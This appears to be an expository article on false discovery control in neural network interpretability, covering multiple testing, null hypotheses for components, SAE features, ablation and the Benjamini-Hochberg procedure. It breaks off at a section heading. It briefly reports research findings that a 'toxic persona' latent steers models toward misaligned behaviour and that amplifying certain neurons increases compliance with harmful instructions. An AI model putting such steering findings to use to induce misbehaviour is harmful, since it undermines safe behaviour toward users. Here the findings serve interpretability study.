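# False discovery control in interpretability: why a controlled average error rate does not bound the errors of one study

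## Claims about network components as many tests at once

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. Developers design the training process that sets these weights, but they cannot tell from the weights why the network gives a particular answer. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. In much of this research, a researcher picks one behaviour, such as judging whether a film review is favourable, and reports which of the network's internal parts are involved in it.

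A network has so many internal parts that any measure a researcher applies to all of them will single out some by luck. False discovery control is a family of statistical methods for limiting such false findings. Researchers in genomics and brain imaging, who test thousands of genes or brain locations at once, have used these methods for decades, and some interpretability researchers now do too.

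### The parts that studies report

A component is any internal part of a network that a study may report. The smallest is the neuron, a unit that computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the text of Amazon product reviews one byte at a time, and found that one unit tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone sorted IMDb film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. The network wrote favourable reviews when the unit was fixed at a positive value and mostly unfavourable ones when it was fixed at a negative value.

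Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Many researchers therefore study directions, which are patterns of activation spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that learns many such directions and rewrites each activation pattern as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is called an SAE feature, or latent. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) makes a typical claim about one feature, latent 10, which it names the "toxic persona" latent. The training documents that activated this latent most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters, and it was the most effective of all the latents at steering the model towards misaligned behaviour.

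Current language models are transformers, which also contain attention heads. A head carries information from one position in a text to another. Induction heads, for instance, attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, which helps a model continue a repeated sequence. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks heads by how strongly they do this on repeated random text and labels the top five in each model as its induction heads. The usual check on such a claim is ablation, which *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes as removing a head, measuring the change in performance and inferring whether the task needed it. In practice, removing a head means setting its contribution to zero or to an average value. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ablating the five induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and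 63.7% of the gain on repeated text.

A larger claim is that a set of components and the connections between them, called a circuit, together carry out a behaviour. A standard example, from Kevin Wang and colleagues in 2022, is a circuit in the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The circuit identifies indirect objects, so that the model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The candidates for a circuit include connections as well as heads, so there are far more candidates than for heads alone.

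### From scores to a list

These claims come from broadly similar procedures. Researchers choose a behaviour, score every component for its relation to that behaviour, apply a cutoff, and report the components that pass. In *H-Neurons*, for example, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied hallucination, in which a language model states something false but plausible. They sampled several answers to each question in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and assembled a balanced set of true and false answers.

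They then scored each neuron in the model's feed-forward layers by how much it contributed to its layer's output while the model was producing the answer. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, has 34 layers of 10,240 such neurons, or 348,160 candidates. To select neurons, they trained a classifier to predict from these scores whether an answer was false, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to exactly zero. They called the neurons whose weights were not zero "H-Neurons". In Gemma 3 4B, these were about one neuron in 10,000, or about 35 neurons.

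Researchers usually run some further test on the components that pass the first one before publishing. A classifier that used only the H-Neurons of Gemma 3 4B detected false TriviaQA answers with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for one that used an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activations of H-Neurons by factors between zero and three. As the factor rose, the models they tested generally became more compliant, accepting false premises, giving way to mistaken corrections and following harmful instructions more often.

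Studies of other components follow the same sequence with different scores and cutoffs. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) describe researchers who rank SAE latents by correlation with the behaviour, by the difference in average activation between two classes of text, or by a separate statistical test for each latent. The researchers then steer or ablate the latents they have selected, although a feature that predicts a behaviour need not cause it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) scores every attention head by how much the head pushes a model towards the answer letters A to D on multiple-choice questions. It then ablates the top-ranked heads on a separate set of questions and compares the effect with that of ablating random heads from the same layers.

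A cutoff can select heads by chance. A rule that keeps the top five heads will return five heads from any network, including one in which no head is involved in the behaviour. If a model has 1,024 heads and their scores are pure noise following a bell curve, the highest score will typically be more than three standard deviations above the average, which would look impressive if a researcher had examined that head alone. Ablating the selected heads together on fresh data guards against a list that is worthless as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about each head, because two or three important heads can account for the effect even when several others on the list are irrelevant.

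### What chance alone produces

Statisticians handle the problem by testing, for each component, the null hypothesis that it has no relevance to the behaviour. A component for which this hypothesis is true is a null component. The p-value of a component's score is the probability that a null component would score at least as high. A common convention is to call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%. This is a reasonable safeguard for a single test, since a null component is called significant only one time in twenty.

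The safeguard fails when there are many tests. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, asks the reader to imagine an SAE with 32,000 features and a researcher who is looking for the ones related to sentiment. Suppose that none of them is. Testing each at the 5% level still yields, on average,

32,000 × 0.05 = 1,600

apparent findings. That average holds even if the features are correlated with one another. If the tests are independent, the count will rarely stray more than about 80 from 1,600. A researcher who did not know how many features had gone into the search could easily mistake the result for a rich representation of sentiment. Even 100 independent tests of null components produce at least one false finding with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

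In a more realistic case, 320 of the 32,000 features are relevant and the test detects 80% of them. The list then contains 256 relevant features and about 1,584 null ones (5% of the remaining 31,680), so roughly 86% of it is false. Tightening the cutoff to 0.1% reduces the null features to about 32. If the stricter test still detects half of the relevant features, the list contains 160 of them and is about 17% false. Both percentages depend on how many relevant features exist and how easily the test detects them, and a researcher knows neither in advance.

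A multiple testing correction adjusts the cutoff for the number of tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by that number. With 32,000 features, each would need a p-value below about 0.0000016, and the probability of even one false finding would be at most 5%. Many relevant features would also miss this cutoff. Other corrections are more lenient and control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of null components in the list. According to Enkhbayar, interpretability researchers have often used no correction. They have picked features that look interpretable, set arbitrary thresholds on activation strength, or reported correlations without accounting for how many they examined.

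### A dead salmon and an untrained network

Brain imaging had a similar problem. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found a statistically significant response in 16 of 8,064 small volumes of the image at an uncorrected threshold of 0.1%. After they corrected for the number of tests, no volume was significant, even at a relaxed threshold of 25%.

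Every major software package for such scans already included a correction, but not everyone used it. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues checked brain-imaging articles from 2008 in five journals and found that the share applying a correction ranged from 60% to 75% by journal.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) reported an equivalent result for language models in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They replaced the trained weights of BERT, a language model, with random ones, so that it had learned nothing. They fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged its internal activations over each sentence, and extracted the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Several of these directions correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted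 sentiment better than chance on sentences outside its training data.

These two results probably have different causes. A search through many directions will turn up some correlations by luck, which a correction for multiple tests addresses. Luck is less likely to explain a probe that succeeds on new sentences. A random network still passes along information about the words it receives, and words such as "awful" and "superb" often indicate whether a review is positive or negative. A probe can pick up that information even if the network has computed nothing of interest.

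For this reason, Méloux and colleagues propose comparing a result with those from copies of the network with random weights, rather than with random guessing. A researcher repeats the whole analysis on B such copies. If r of them do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + r)/(B + 1). The researchers ran this test on probes for trained BERT, using 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies. Every layer predicted sentiment far better than random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. That does not prove that BERT's training contributed nothing, and the later layers did show an upward trend. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies.

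In the view of Méloux and colleagues, artefacts like the salmon are the easy case. An adjustment for multiple comparisons corrects the original oversight, and they call fixing such artefacts "a very low bar for interpretability". Four problems in their account would need attention even from a researcher who had cleared it:

- Finite data: a method sees only a limited sample of inputs and interventions, so another sample might have led to a different explanation.
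- Misspecification: the class of explanations under consideration, such as single linear directions, may not contain a good one.
- Underspecification: many different explanations may fit the same observations equally well, with nothing in the data to choose between them.
- Overdetermination: a network may have several pathways that are each sufficient for a behaviour, so that incompatible causal stories all pass the same test.

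The H-Neurons are an example of underspecification. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B with stricter labelling of answers. The selected neurons again predicted hallucination, and silencing them lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, a larger drop than silencing random neurons in the same layers caused. However, 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions correlated strongly with at least one neuron outside the selection. When neurons carry nearly the same information, a penalty of this kind tends to keep one and discard the others more or less arbitrarily. The selected neurons were useful predictors, but others might have predicted hallucination equally well, and adjusting for the number of tests would not have revealed this.

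Even when a study applies a correction, the number of false positives among its findings remains uncertain. Enkhbayar chose 129 SAE features with a procedure designed to hold the false discovery rate at 10%, and concluded that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". But the procedure limits the average proportion of false positives over imagined repetitions of the study, so the proportion among the 129 features from this single run could exceed 10%.

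## What makes a reported component a false discovery

Before asking how far the share of null components in one study can stray from its average, a reader needs to know which components count as null. For any reported list, the false discovery proportion (FDP) is

FDP = null components in the list ÷ all components in the list,

or zero if the list is empty. The denominator is a matter of counting. The numerator depends on the null hypothesis, and interpretability researchers work with at least three, often without saying which one they mean. A component can be null under one of them and relevant under another.

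### Three null hypotheses

Suppose a researcher records the activations of many components on many texts, together with an outcome Y for each text. Let X_j be the activation of component j, and let X_−j be the activations of all the other components in the study. "No relevance" can then mean any of the following:

- Marginal null: X_j and Y are independent. On its own, the component's activation gives no help in predicting the outcome.
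- Conditional null: X_j and Y are independent given X_−j. Someone who already knows the other activations learns nothing more about the outcome from this one.
- Intervention null: a stated change to the component leaves the model's output as it was. The change might be an ablation, or the addition of a fixed amount to the activation.

Researchers who rank features by correlation or class averages look for departures from the marginal null. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) adopted the conditional null for model-X knockoffs, a method that selects variables by comparing each one with a synthetic copy. The 10% limit on Enkhbayar's 129 features therefore concerns the conditional null. Ablation and steering experiments test the intervention null.

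Correlation between components is the usual reason the marginal and conditional nulls disagree. For example, in a set of film reviews where favourable reviewers use more exclamation marks, one feature might respond to praise and another to exclamation marks. Both features would predict whether a review is favourable. If exclamation marks add no information once the praise is known, the exclamation-mark feature is a true discovery under the marginal null and a false one under the conditional null.

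Geneticists face the same situation, because neighbouring genetic variants tend to occur together. Some argue that reporting an irrelevant variant is still useful when it is next to a relevant one. Candès and colleagues accept that this can be useful, but point out that the researcher is then reporting regions of the genome while the false discovery rate still counts single variants, so the rate can be completely misleading.

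A component can also be null under the marginal definition but relevant under the conditional one. In a toy example from the same paper, X₁ and X₂ are independent coin flips with values 0 and 1, and Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Y is independent of each flip alone, so the marginal null holds for both. The conditional null is false for both because the two flips together determine Y. A researcher who screened components one at a time would discard both.

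The same example shows that the intervention null is ambiguous. Suppose a network computes Y from the two flips, and a researcher ablates X₁ by setting it to 0. Whenever X₁ was 1, the output changes from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The average change is therefore zero, although the ablation alters the output on half of all inputs. X₁ would be null if the study tests for an average effect, but not if it tests for an effect on at least one input.

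### Human labels and model outputs

The outcome Y can be a label that a person gives to the input, such as "favourable review", or an output of the model, such as the probability it assigns to a particular next word. The marginal and conditional nulls make sense for both, but the intervention null makes sense only for a model output, because editing an activation cannot change the label a person gave.

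A feature can predict the label well without affecting the model's output. Méloux and colleagues call the resulting error an estimand/claim mismatch, because the researcher measures one quantity but makes a claim about another. In one experiment, they used the internal activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. The embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any layer processes them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. A direction that carries this information is a true discovery about the label, whether or not later layers use it.

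Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately for SAE features in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. For each feature, they listed the 20 vocabulary items that its direction most favours. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating words that appear on this list. Its output score measures how much the model's probability for the listed items rises when a researcher turns the feature up.

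Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Turning it up moderately had no visible effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up produced fluent sentences about hair. Input scores were generally high in early layers and output scores in late ones. Features in the middle layers scored low on both, but they may still contribute to intermediate steps that neither score captures.

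A related problem arises when a feature responds to something that often accompanies what its label describes, rather than to the thing itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested features that researchers would normally describe as representing reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between step-by-step reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activate each feature, such as "wait" or "let", into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

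These features are true discoveries under the marginal null, because their activation differs between the two kinds of text. A correction for multiple tests would and should keep them. The only doubt is whether they are features of reasoning, which no test on the original label could have settled.

### Copies and backup pathways

The three nulls disagree most when features are redundant. If two features have identical activations, neither adds anything once the other is known, so both are null under the conditional null, even if together they are the best predictor available. There is also no unique smallest set of relevant variables, since either copy would do. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) gives this lack of uniqueness as a reason for defining null variables one at a time, by conditional independence. That definition classifies every variable, but it treats both exact copies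 as irrelevant.

Guo and colleagues use a pair of copies to show how interventions differ from both kinds of association. In their example, the network's output equals the second copy, and only an intervention can tell the two copies apart. A probe trained on the first copy predicts that raising it by one unit will raise the output by one unit. The actual effect is zero because the network does not use the first copy.

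Interventions can also miss causes when an effect is overdetermined. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a house that burns down after both a grease fire and a lightning strike, where preventing only one would not have saved the house.

 In the same way, a model whose behaviour survives an ablation may still have been using the component that the researcher removed.

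Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in which an input X is either 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one node is 1. Setting only one node to zero does not change the output, because the other still carries the signal. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both nodes reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit does not identify a unique one, because the two single-node circuits are the same size.

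A different intervention can separate the candidates. If a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output changes from 0 to 1, so A is relevant under that intervention although it is null under ablation. The same is true of B, and only the circuit with both nodes predicts all of these results. The researchers in this example knew in advance which interventions would separate the candidates, but finding such interventions for a large network is an open problem.

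The table below shows which components in these examples are relevant under each null hypothesis, with the network's output as the outcome. "Relevant" means that hypothesis is false for the component.

| Component | Marginal null | Conditional null | Intervention null, with ablation to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two coin flips that jointly fix the output | Null | Relevant | Relevant on half of inputs, zero on average |
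| A copy that the network does not read | Relevant | Null | Null |
| A copy that the network reads | Relevant | Null | Relevant |
| One of two sufficient pathways | Relevant | Null | Null alone, relevant if both go |

A study that reported the two sufficient pathways would have a false discovery proportion of 0% under the marginal null, but 100% under either the conditional null or a null about ablating one component at a time. Treating the pair as a single unit resolves the conflict, because the pair predicts the output and ablating both pathways changes it, but the researcher has to know which components to group.

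*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) concludes that ablation-based methods probably miss more relevant components than researchers expect. Some backup components become active only when the main component fails, and a researcher can find these by ablating the main component and then searching again. When two components are active at the same time and each is sufficient, there is no main component to ablate first. The researcher may then have to search over sets of components, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of components.

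This kind of redundancy also occurs in real models. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated SAE features that respond to a single word. This significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of the 208 layers they tested, across seven pairings of a model with a set of SAEs. But with the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the word still ended up within a factor of two of its original rank among the model's predictions 96–98% of the time. Features from two other families had more lasting effects on the same base model. Whether a feature is null under ablation can therefore depend on the SAE's training as well as on the model.

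### What recorded activations leave open

SAEs raise a further difficulty for the conditional null. In Gemma 2 2B, the activation at each position in a text is a vector of 2,304 numbers, and a standard SAE computes 16,384 features from it. Such a dictionary is called overcomplete because it has more features than the activation has dimensions. All the features are functions of the same vector, so knowing many of them may be enough to work out the rest.

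In a three-variable example from Candès and colleagues, X₁ and X₂ are independent, X₃ = X₁ − X₂, and the outcome depends on X₁ + X₂ plus random noise. Any two of the variables determine the third, so each adds no information once the other two are known. All three are therefore null, even though together they determine everything about the outcome except the noise.

It is unclear how closely real SAEs match this case. Most SAE features are inactive on any given text, and an inactive feature gives little information about the underlying vector. But a network's activations are normally determined by its input, so if the other 16,383 activations are enough to identify the text, they also determine the remaining one. The conditional null, read literally, would then be true of every feature, and every feature on any reported list would be a false discovery.

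Candès and colleagues regard such cases as a subtlety that should not distract researchers. Adding a little independent noise to X₃ makes X₁ and X₂ relevant and leaves X₃ null, as intuition suggests. In a network, though, that noise may exist only in the statistical model the researcher fits to the activations. The conditional null is then well defined, but which features are null depends partly on the fitted model.

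The three variables also show why recorded data may not settle the intervention null. Suppose one network computes X₁ + X₂ and another computes 2X₁ − X₃. Because X₃ always equals X₁ − X₂ on natural inputs, the two networks give the same output on every text. If a researcher raises X₃ by one unit and holds the others fixed, the first network's output stays the same and the second's falls by one. No one could predict which would happen from the recorded activations and outputs alone.

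Guo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let H be the activation vector, F(H) the model's output, and Δ(H) the edit that an intervention makes. To a first approximation, the average effect of the intervention is

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)].

The gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which the output changes with each number in H. The formula multiplies each part of the edit by the corresponding rate, adds up the products, and averages the total over prompts. Guo and colleagues call the result the intervention's attribution.

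They showed that if the average edit points even partly outside the directions in which natural activations vary, the recorded data are compatible with any value of α, whether positive, negative or zero. The proof assumes that adding a linear term to one candidate function for F yields another candidate. The result applies to any score calculated only from recorded activations and outcomes, including correlations, probe coefficients and tests of conditional independence. In their evaluation, they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, so the activations in each group could vary in at most ten directions. Almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions.

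Interpretability researchers have the network, so they can compute the gradient directly as well as analyze recorded data. Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches in four language models. They first selected features with an observational importance measure and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for controlling the false discovery rate. This selected 39 features in Gemma 2 9B for questions about the languages of different countries.

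Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish". Ablating the top-ranked feature changed this to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, though the edit was a quarter as large. The gradient approximately predicted both changes. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, and their selection rule required the gradient-based selection to do better, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

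Their aggregate results are better evidence. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, while a linear probe did so in only 17–35%. The probe scored below the 50% expected from guessing, mainly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe often predicted no change because it read activations only at the last position in the prompt, where many of the features were inactive. Probes that averaged over all positions rarely predicted no change, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16–54% of cases.

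The choice of score also affected which features were selected. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating features selected by attribution had a larger average effect on new prompts than ablating features selected by correlation. Attribution's advantage over the original importance measure was less certain, with a confidence interval that included zero. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to choose them for steering.

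Attribution is also limited because it describes small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered features at five times their maximum observed activation, the response per unit differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases. A feature can therefore be null for a small edit and relevant for a large one, so a claim about an intervention needs to include the intervention's size.

### Enriched features under ablation

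*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment that applied two definitions of relevance to the same list of features. The researchers trained four SAEs on two small Pythia models. They used separate text for training the SAEs, interpreting the features, and testing the interpretations.

The researchers interpreted each feature by finding the next word that was most over-represented where the feature was active. They counted a feature as enriched for that word if the word followed more than four times as often as usual. To check this criterion, they applied it to four artificial null features for each SAE, including a random direction and a scrambled copy of a real feature. All 16 failed it, but the researchers say this check "tests little" because none scored above 1.2. Even the one designed to resemble a real feature had lost nearly all of the original's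 enrichment, which was above 130.

They then took the 150 most enriched features from each SAE and ablated them on the third part of the text. An ablation supported the interpretation if it harmed the model's predictions of the associated word, and did so significantly more than it harmed predictions elsewhere. They also ablated control features that were active about as often and as strongly but associated with other words. Of the 600 selected features, 405 had enough occurrences of their word and a suitable control. Ablation supported the interpretation of 45% of these, compared with 0.5% of the controls.

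Enrichment was informative, because enriched features had specific effects far more often than controls matched for activity. But more than half of the enriched features failed the test. The results were similar in a first run, before the researchers changed several parts of the analysis, with 46% of enriched features and 7% of controls supported.

The other 55% are not necessarily false discoveries, because the test may have failed to reject the null hypothesis where there was a real effect. To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers ablated directions that, by their calculations, strongly influenced each word. In the smaller Pythia model, the test detected 90% of these directions. In one layer of the larger model, 93% of the ablations harmed predictions of the word less than predictions elsewhere, so the researchers could not use them to check the test in that layer.

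In the smaller model, ablation supported 40% of the enriched features. If the test detected 90% of the real effects among these features, as it did among the calibration directions, the true share would be about 44%, and poor sensitivity would explain little of the shortfall. But the researchers chose the calibration directions for their strong influence. Real features probably have weaker effects, which the test would miss more often.

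A feature may also fail an ablation test because a backup compensates for its loss, or because ablation is the wrong intervention for its role. When the researchers instead activated features where they were normally inactive, the results supported 100 of the 222 features that ablation had not. Counting either intervention as support raised the share of features supported from 45% to 70%, although the activation test had no matched controls.

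The FDP of these 405 features thus depends on what is claimed about them. Almost all of them are probably associated with particular words, since typical enrichment was more than ten times the threshold, but up to about 55% could be false discoveries if the claim is that removing each feature specifically harms the prediction of those words. A procedure that guaranteed a low FDP for the first claim would not limit the FDP for the second.

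## Why control of the average leaves a single study open

Once a study has settled on a null hypothesis, the false discovery proportion (FDP) of its list is a definite number, but the researchers cannot calculate it because they do not know which of the reported components are null. They can choose a selection procedure that limits the false discovery rate, which is the average FDP over repetitions of the study. That average can be low even when most of the components on the list they publish are null.

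### Four measures of false findings

Let R be the number of components on a list and V the number of those that are null. Researchers observe R but not V. Statisticians use the two numbers to define four quantities:

- False discovery proportion: FDP = V / max(R, 1), which is the earlier definition in symbols.
- False discovery rate: FDR = E[FDP], the average FDP over repetitions of the study.
- False discovery exceedance: FDX = P(FDP > γ), the probability that the FDP is above a limit γ, such as 10%, that the researcher sets in advance.
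- k-familywise error rate: k-FWER = P(V ≥ k), the probability of reporting at least k null components. With k = 1, this is the ordinary familywise error rate, which the Bonferroni correction controls.

A repetition means drawing a new sample of texts and rerunning the whole analysis on the same network. The FDP changes between repetitions because different null components happen to score well. The other three quantities stay the same because they describe the procedure rather than any particular list.

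*New procedures controlling the false discovery proportion via Romano-Wolf's heuristic* (2013) traces the FDP to the 1960s, when the statistician Eklund proposed it as a solution to the "mass-significance problem". It also notes that the FDP exceeds γ exactly when V is at least ⌊γR⌋ + 1, where ⌊γR⌋ is γR rounded down. For a list of 20 components and a limit of 10%, that means three or more null components. Controlling the FDX is therefore similar to controlling the k-FWER, except that the number of errors a researcher tolerates grows with the length of the list.

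### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The FDR became popular much later. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed it as a less strict alternative to the familywise error rate, along with a simple procedure for controlling it. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure works as follows:

1. Choose a target q, such as 10%, and calculate a p-value for each of the m components.
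2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the i-th smallest p-value with the threshold (i/m) × q.
4. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below its threshold. Report that component and all those with smaller p-values. If no p-value meets its threshold, report nothing.

The table below applies the procedure to ten invented p-values with a target of 10%.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold | Reported |
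|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.072 | 0.06 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.07 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.08 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.09 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.10 | No | No |

The largest rank that meets its threshold is 5, so the list has five components. It includes the third, even though its p-value of 0.034 is slightly above its threshold of 0.03. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level would use a cutoff of 0.01 for every component, and only two would pass.

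The thresholds come from an estimate of the FDP. If a researcher reports every component with a p-value of at most t, on average no more than m × t null components will pass. Dividing m × t by the length of the list gives a rough upper estimate of the FDP. In the example, a cutoff of 0.041 gives 10 × 0.041 / 5, or 8.2%, while a cutoff of 0.072 gives 12%. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their procedure finds the longest list for which this estimate is at most q. But m × t only limits the average number of null components that pass, and the number that passed in this study could be quite different.

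Benjamini and Hochberg proved that, when the tests are independent, the FDR of the procedure is at most (m₀/m) × q, where m₀ is the number of null components among the m candidates. Hemerik (2026) notes in the textbook *Multiple Testing* that the limit also holds under certain kinds of positive dependence between the tests. If the null p-values are uniformly distributed and independent of each other and of the non-null p-values, the FDR equals this limit. The true average is then very close to the target q when nearly all the candidates are null, as is plausible in a search through thousands of SAE features.

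A list of five components can only have an FDP of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, so saying that at most 10% of it is false means saying that all five findings are true. The BH procedure with a target of 10% does not guarantee that all five are true.

### From the average to one list

Enkhbayar's conclusion that at most 10% of his 129 features are false positives depends on an argument like this:

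1. The procedure keeps the FDR at or below 10%, provided that its assumptions hold.
2. The FDP therefore averages at most 10% over repetitions of the study.
3. The published list comes from one such repetition.
4. Therefore, at most 10% of the published list is false.

The argument is sound until its last line. Step 2 restates the definition of the FDR, and step 3 is true of any study. But individual values can exceed their average, so step 4 needs the further premise that the FDP never exceeds 10% in any repetition, and no FDR procedure guarantees this. When describing BH in *The Positive False Discovery Rate*, Storey (2003) cautioned that the limit applies to the procedure's long-run behaviour, not to V/R in any given data set.

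Even researchers who know the definition can easily make this mistake. In *Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs*, Thanasutives, Ke and Kawahara (2026) used FDR control to select the terms of physical equations. In the introduction, they describe it as an "explicit, finite-sample bound on the proportion of false discoveries". But in the methods section, they correctly explain that the proportion in a single result may exceed the target, because the guarantee concerns the expected proportion.

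Controlling the FDR at 10% does not even imply that about 10% of the published list is *expected* to be false. The FDR averages over every list the study could have produced, including shorter, longer and empty lists. The researcher wants the average over only the repetitions that would have produced a list like the published one. Benjamini and Hochberg considered this quantity, the expected FDP given the length of the list, and observed that no procedure can keep it below a chosen level in all circumstances.

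Basu, Saretto and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance*, give an extreme example. Suppose that a procedure produces a list with an FDP of 20% in half of all repetitions and an empty list in the other half. The empty lists count as zero, so the FDR is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0% = 10%.

Half of the researchers find nothing, which counts as a 0% error rate, and each of the others gets a list that is 20% false. The average is exactly 10%, so the procedure meets its 10% target even though every list it produces has twice that share of false findings.

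The problem is worse in a study where all the components are null. Any component it reports is a false discovery, so the FDP is 0% if the list is empty and 100% otherwise. The FDR is then the probability of reporting anything. A procedure that controls the FDR at 10% will therefore return an empty list with probability at least 90%, which is a safeguard. But when it reports any components, all of them are false discoveries, and the researcher cannot tell from the guarantee that this has happened.

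### What the average still rules out

Benjamini and Hochberg acknowledged that controlling the FDP in every study would be most desirable, and explained why this is impossible. If all the components are null, reporting even one makes the FDP 100%. Any procedure that can report a component can therefore produce an entirely false list, so no limit below 100% on the FDP of a single study is certain to hold.

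An FDR guarantee does restrict how often high values can occur. Suppose the FDR is 10%, and consider the repetitions in which the FDP is 50% or more. If these made up more than a fifth of all repetitions, they alone would contribute more than 0.2 × 50% = 10% to the average. The FDP cannot be negative, so no other repetition could bring the average back down. The probability of an FDP of 50% or more is therefore at most 20%. This is a case of Markov's inequality, which for any limit c above zero gives

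P(FDP ≥ c) ≤ FDR / c.

The bound is weak at the levels of confidence that researchers usually want. With an FDR of 10%, it allows an FDP of 20% or more in half of all repetitions, or a wholly false list in one of every ten. At 95% confidence it gives no useful limit, because 10% divided by 5% is 200% and the FDP cannot exceed 100%. A researcher who wanted 95% confidence that the FDP is below 50% would need to lower the FDR target to 2.5%, or to 0.5% for an FDP below 10%. Procedures that control the FDX directly are usually a better way to get this confidence, though they too tend to produce shorter lists than BH.

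Markov's bound is the best possible without further assumptions. If one list in five is half false and the others contain no false findings, the FDR is 10% and the probability of an FDP of at least 50% is exactly 20%. The table compares this pattern with three others that have the same FDR.

| Pattern over repetitions | Chance of an FDP above 10% | Chance of an FDP of 50% or more | Average FDP of nonempty lists |
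|---|---|---|---|
| Every list is 10% false | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Half the lists are 20% false, half are empty | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| One list in five is half false, the rest are nonempty and entirely true | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| One list in ten is wholly false, the rest are empty | 10% | 10% | 100% |

BH can produce such patterns and reach Markov's bound even when each p-value is individually valid. In *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, Lehmann and Romano (2005) constructed null p-values that tend to be small together to show that a similar bound on the number of false findings was the best possible. Adding some relevant components to their construction gives an example for the FDP.

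Suppose a study tests 110 components. Ten are relevant and have p-values close to zero, and the other 100 are null. In each repetition of the study, ten null components chosen at random share one p-value, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1. The other 90 share another, drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 1. The p-value of any single null component is still distributed as a null p-value should be. For example, it is below 0.05 in 5% of repetitions.

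With a target of 10%, BH always reports the ten relevant components. It also reports the ten null components with the lower p-value if that p-value is at most (20/110) × 0.10, or about 0.018. This happens in 18.2% of repetitions, and half of the list is then false. In all other repetitions, nothing on the list is false. The FDR is therefore half of 18.2%, or 9.1%, which is below the target. By Markov's inequality, the probability of an FDP of 50% or more is at most 9.1% / 0.5, or 18.2%, which is exactly how often it occurs here.

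### Long lists and correlated tests

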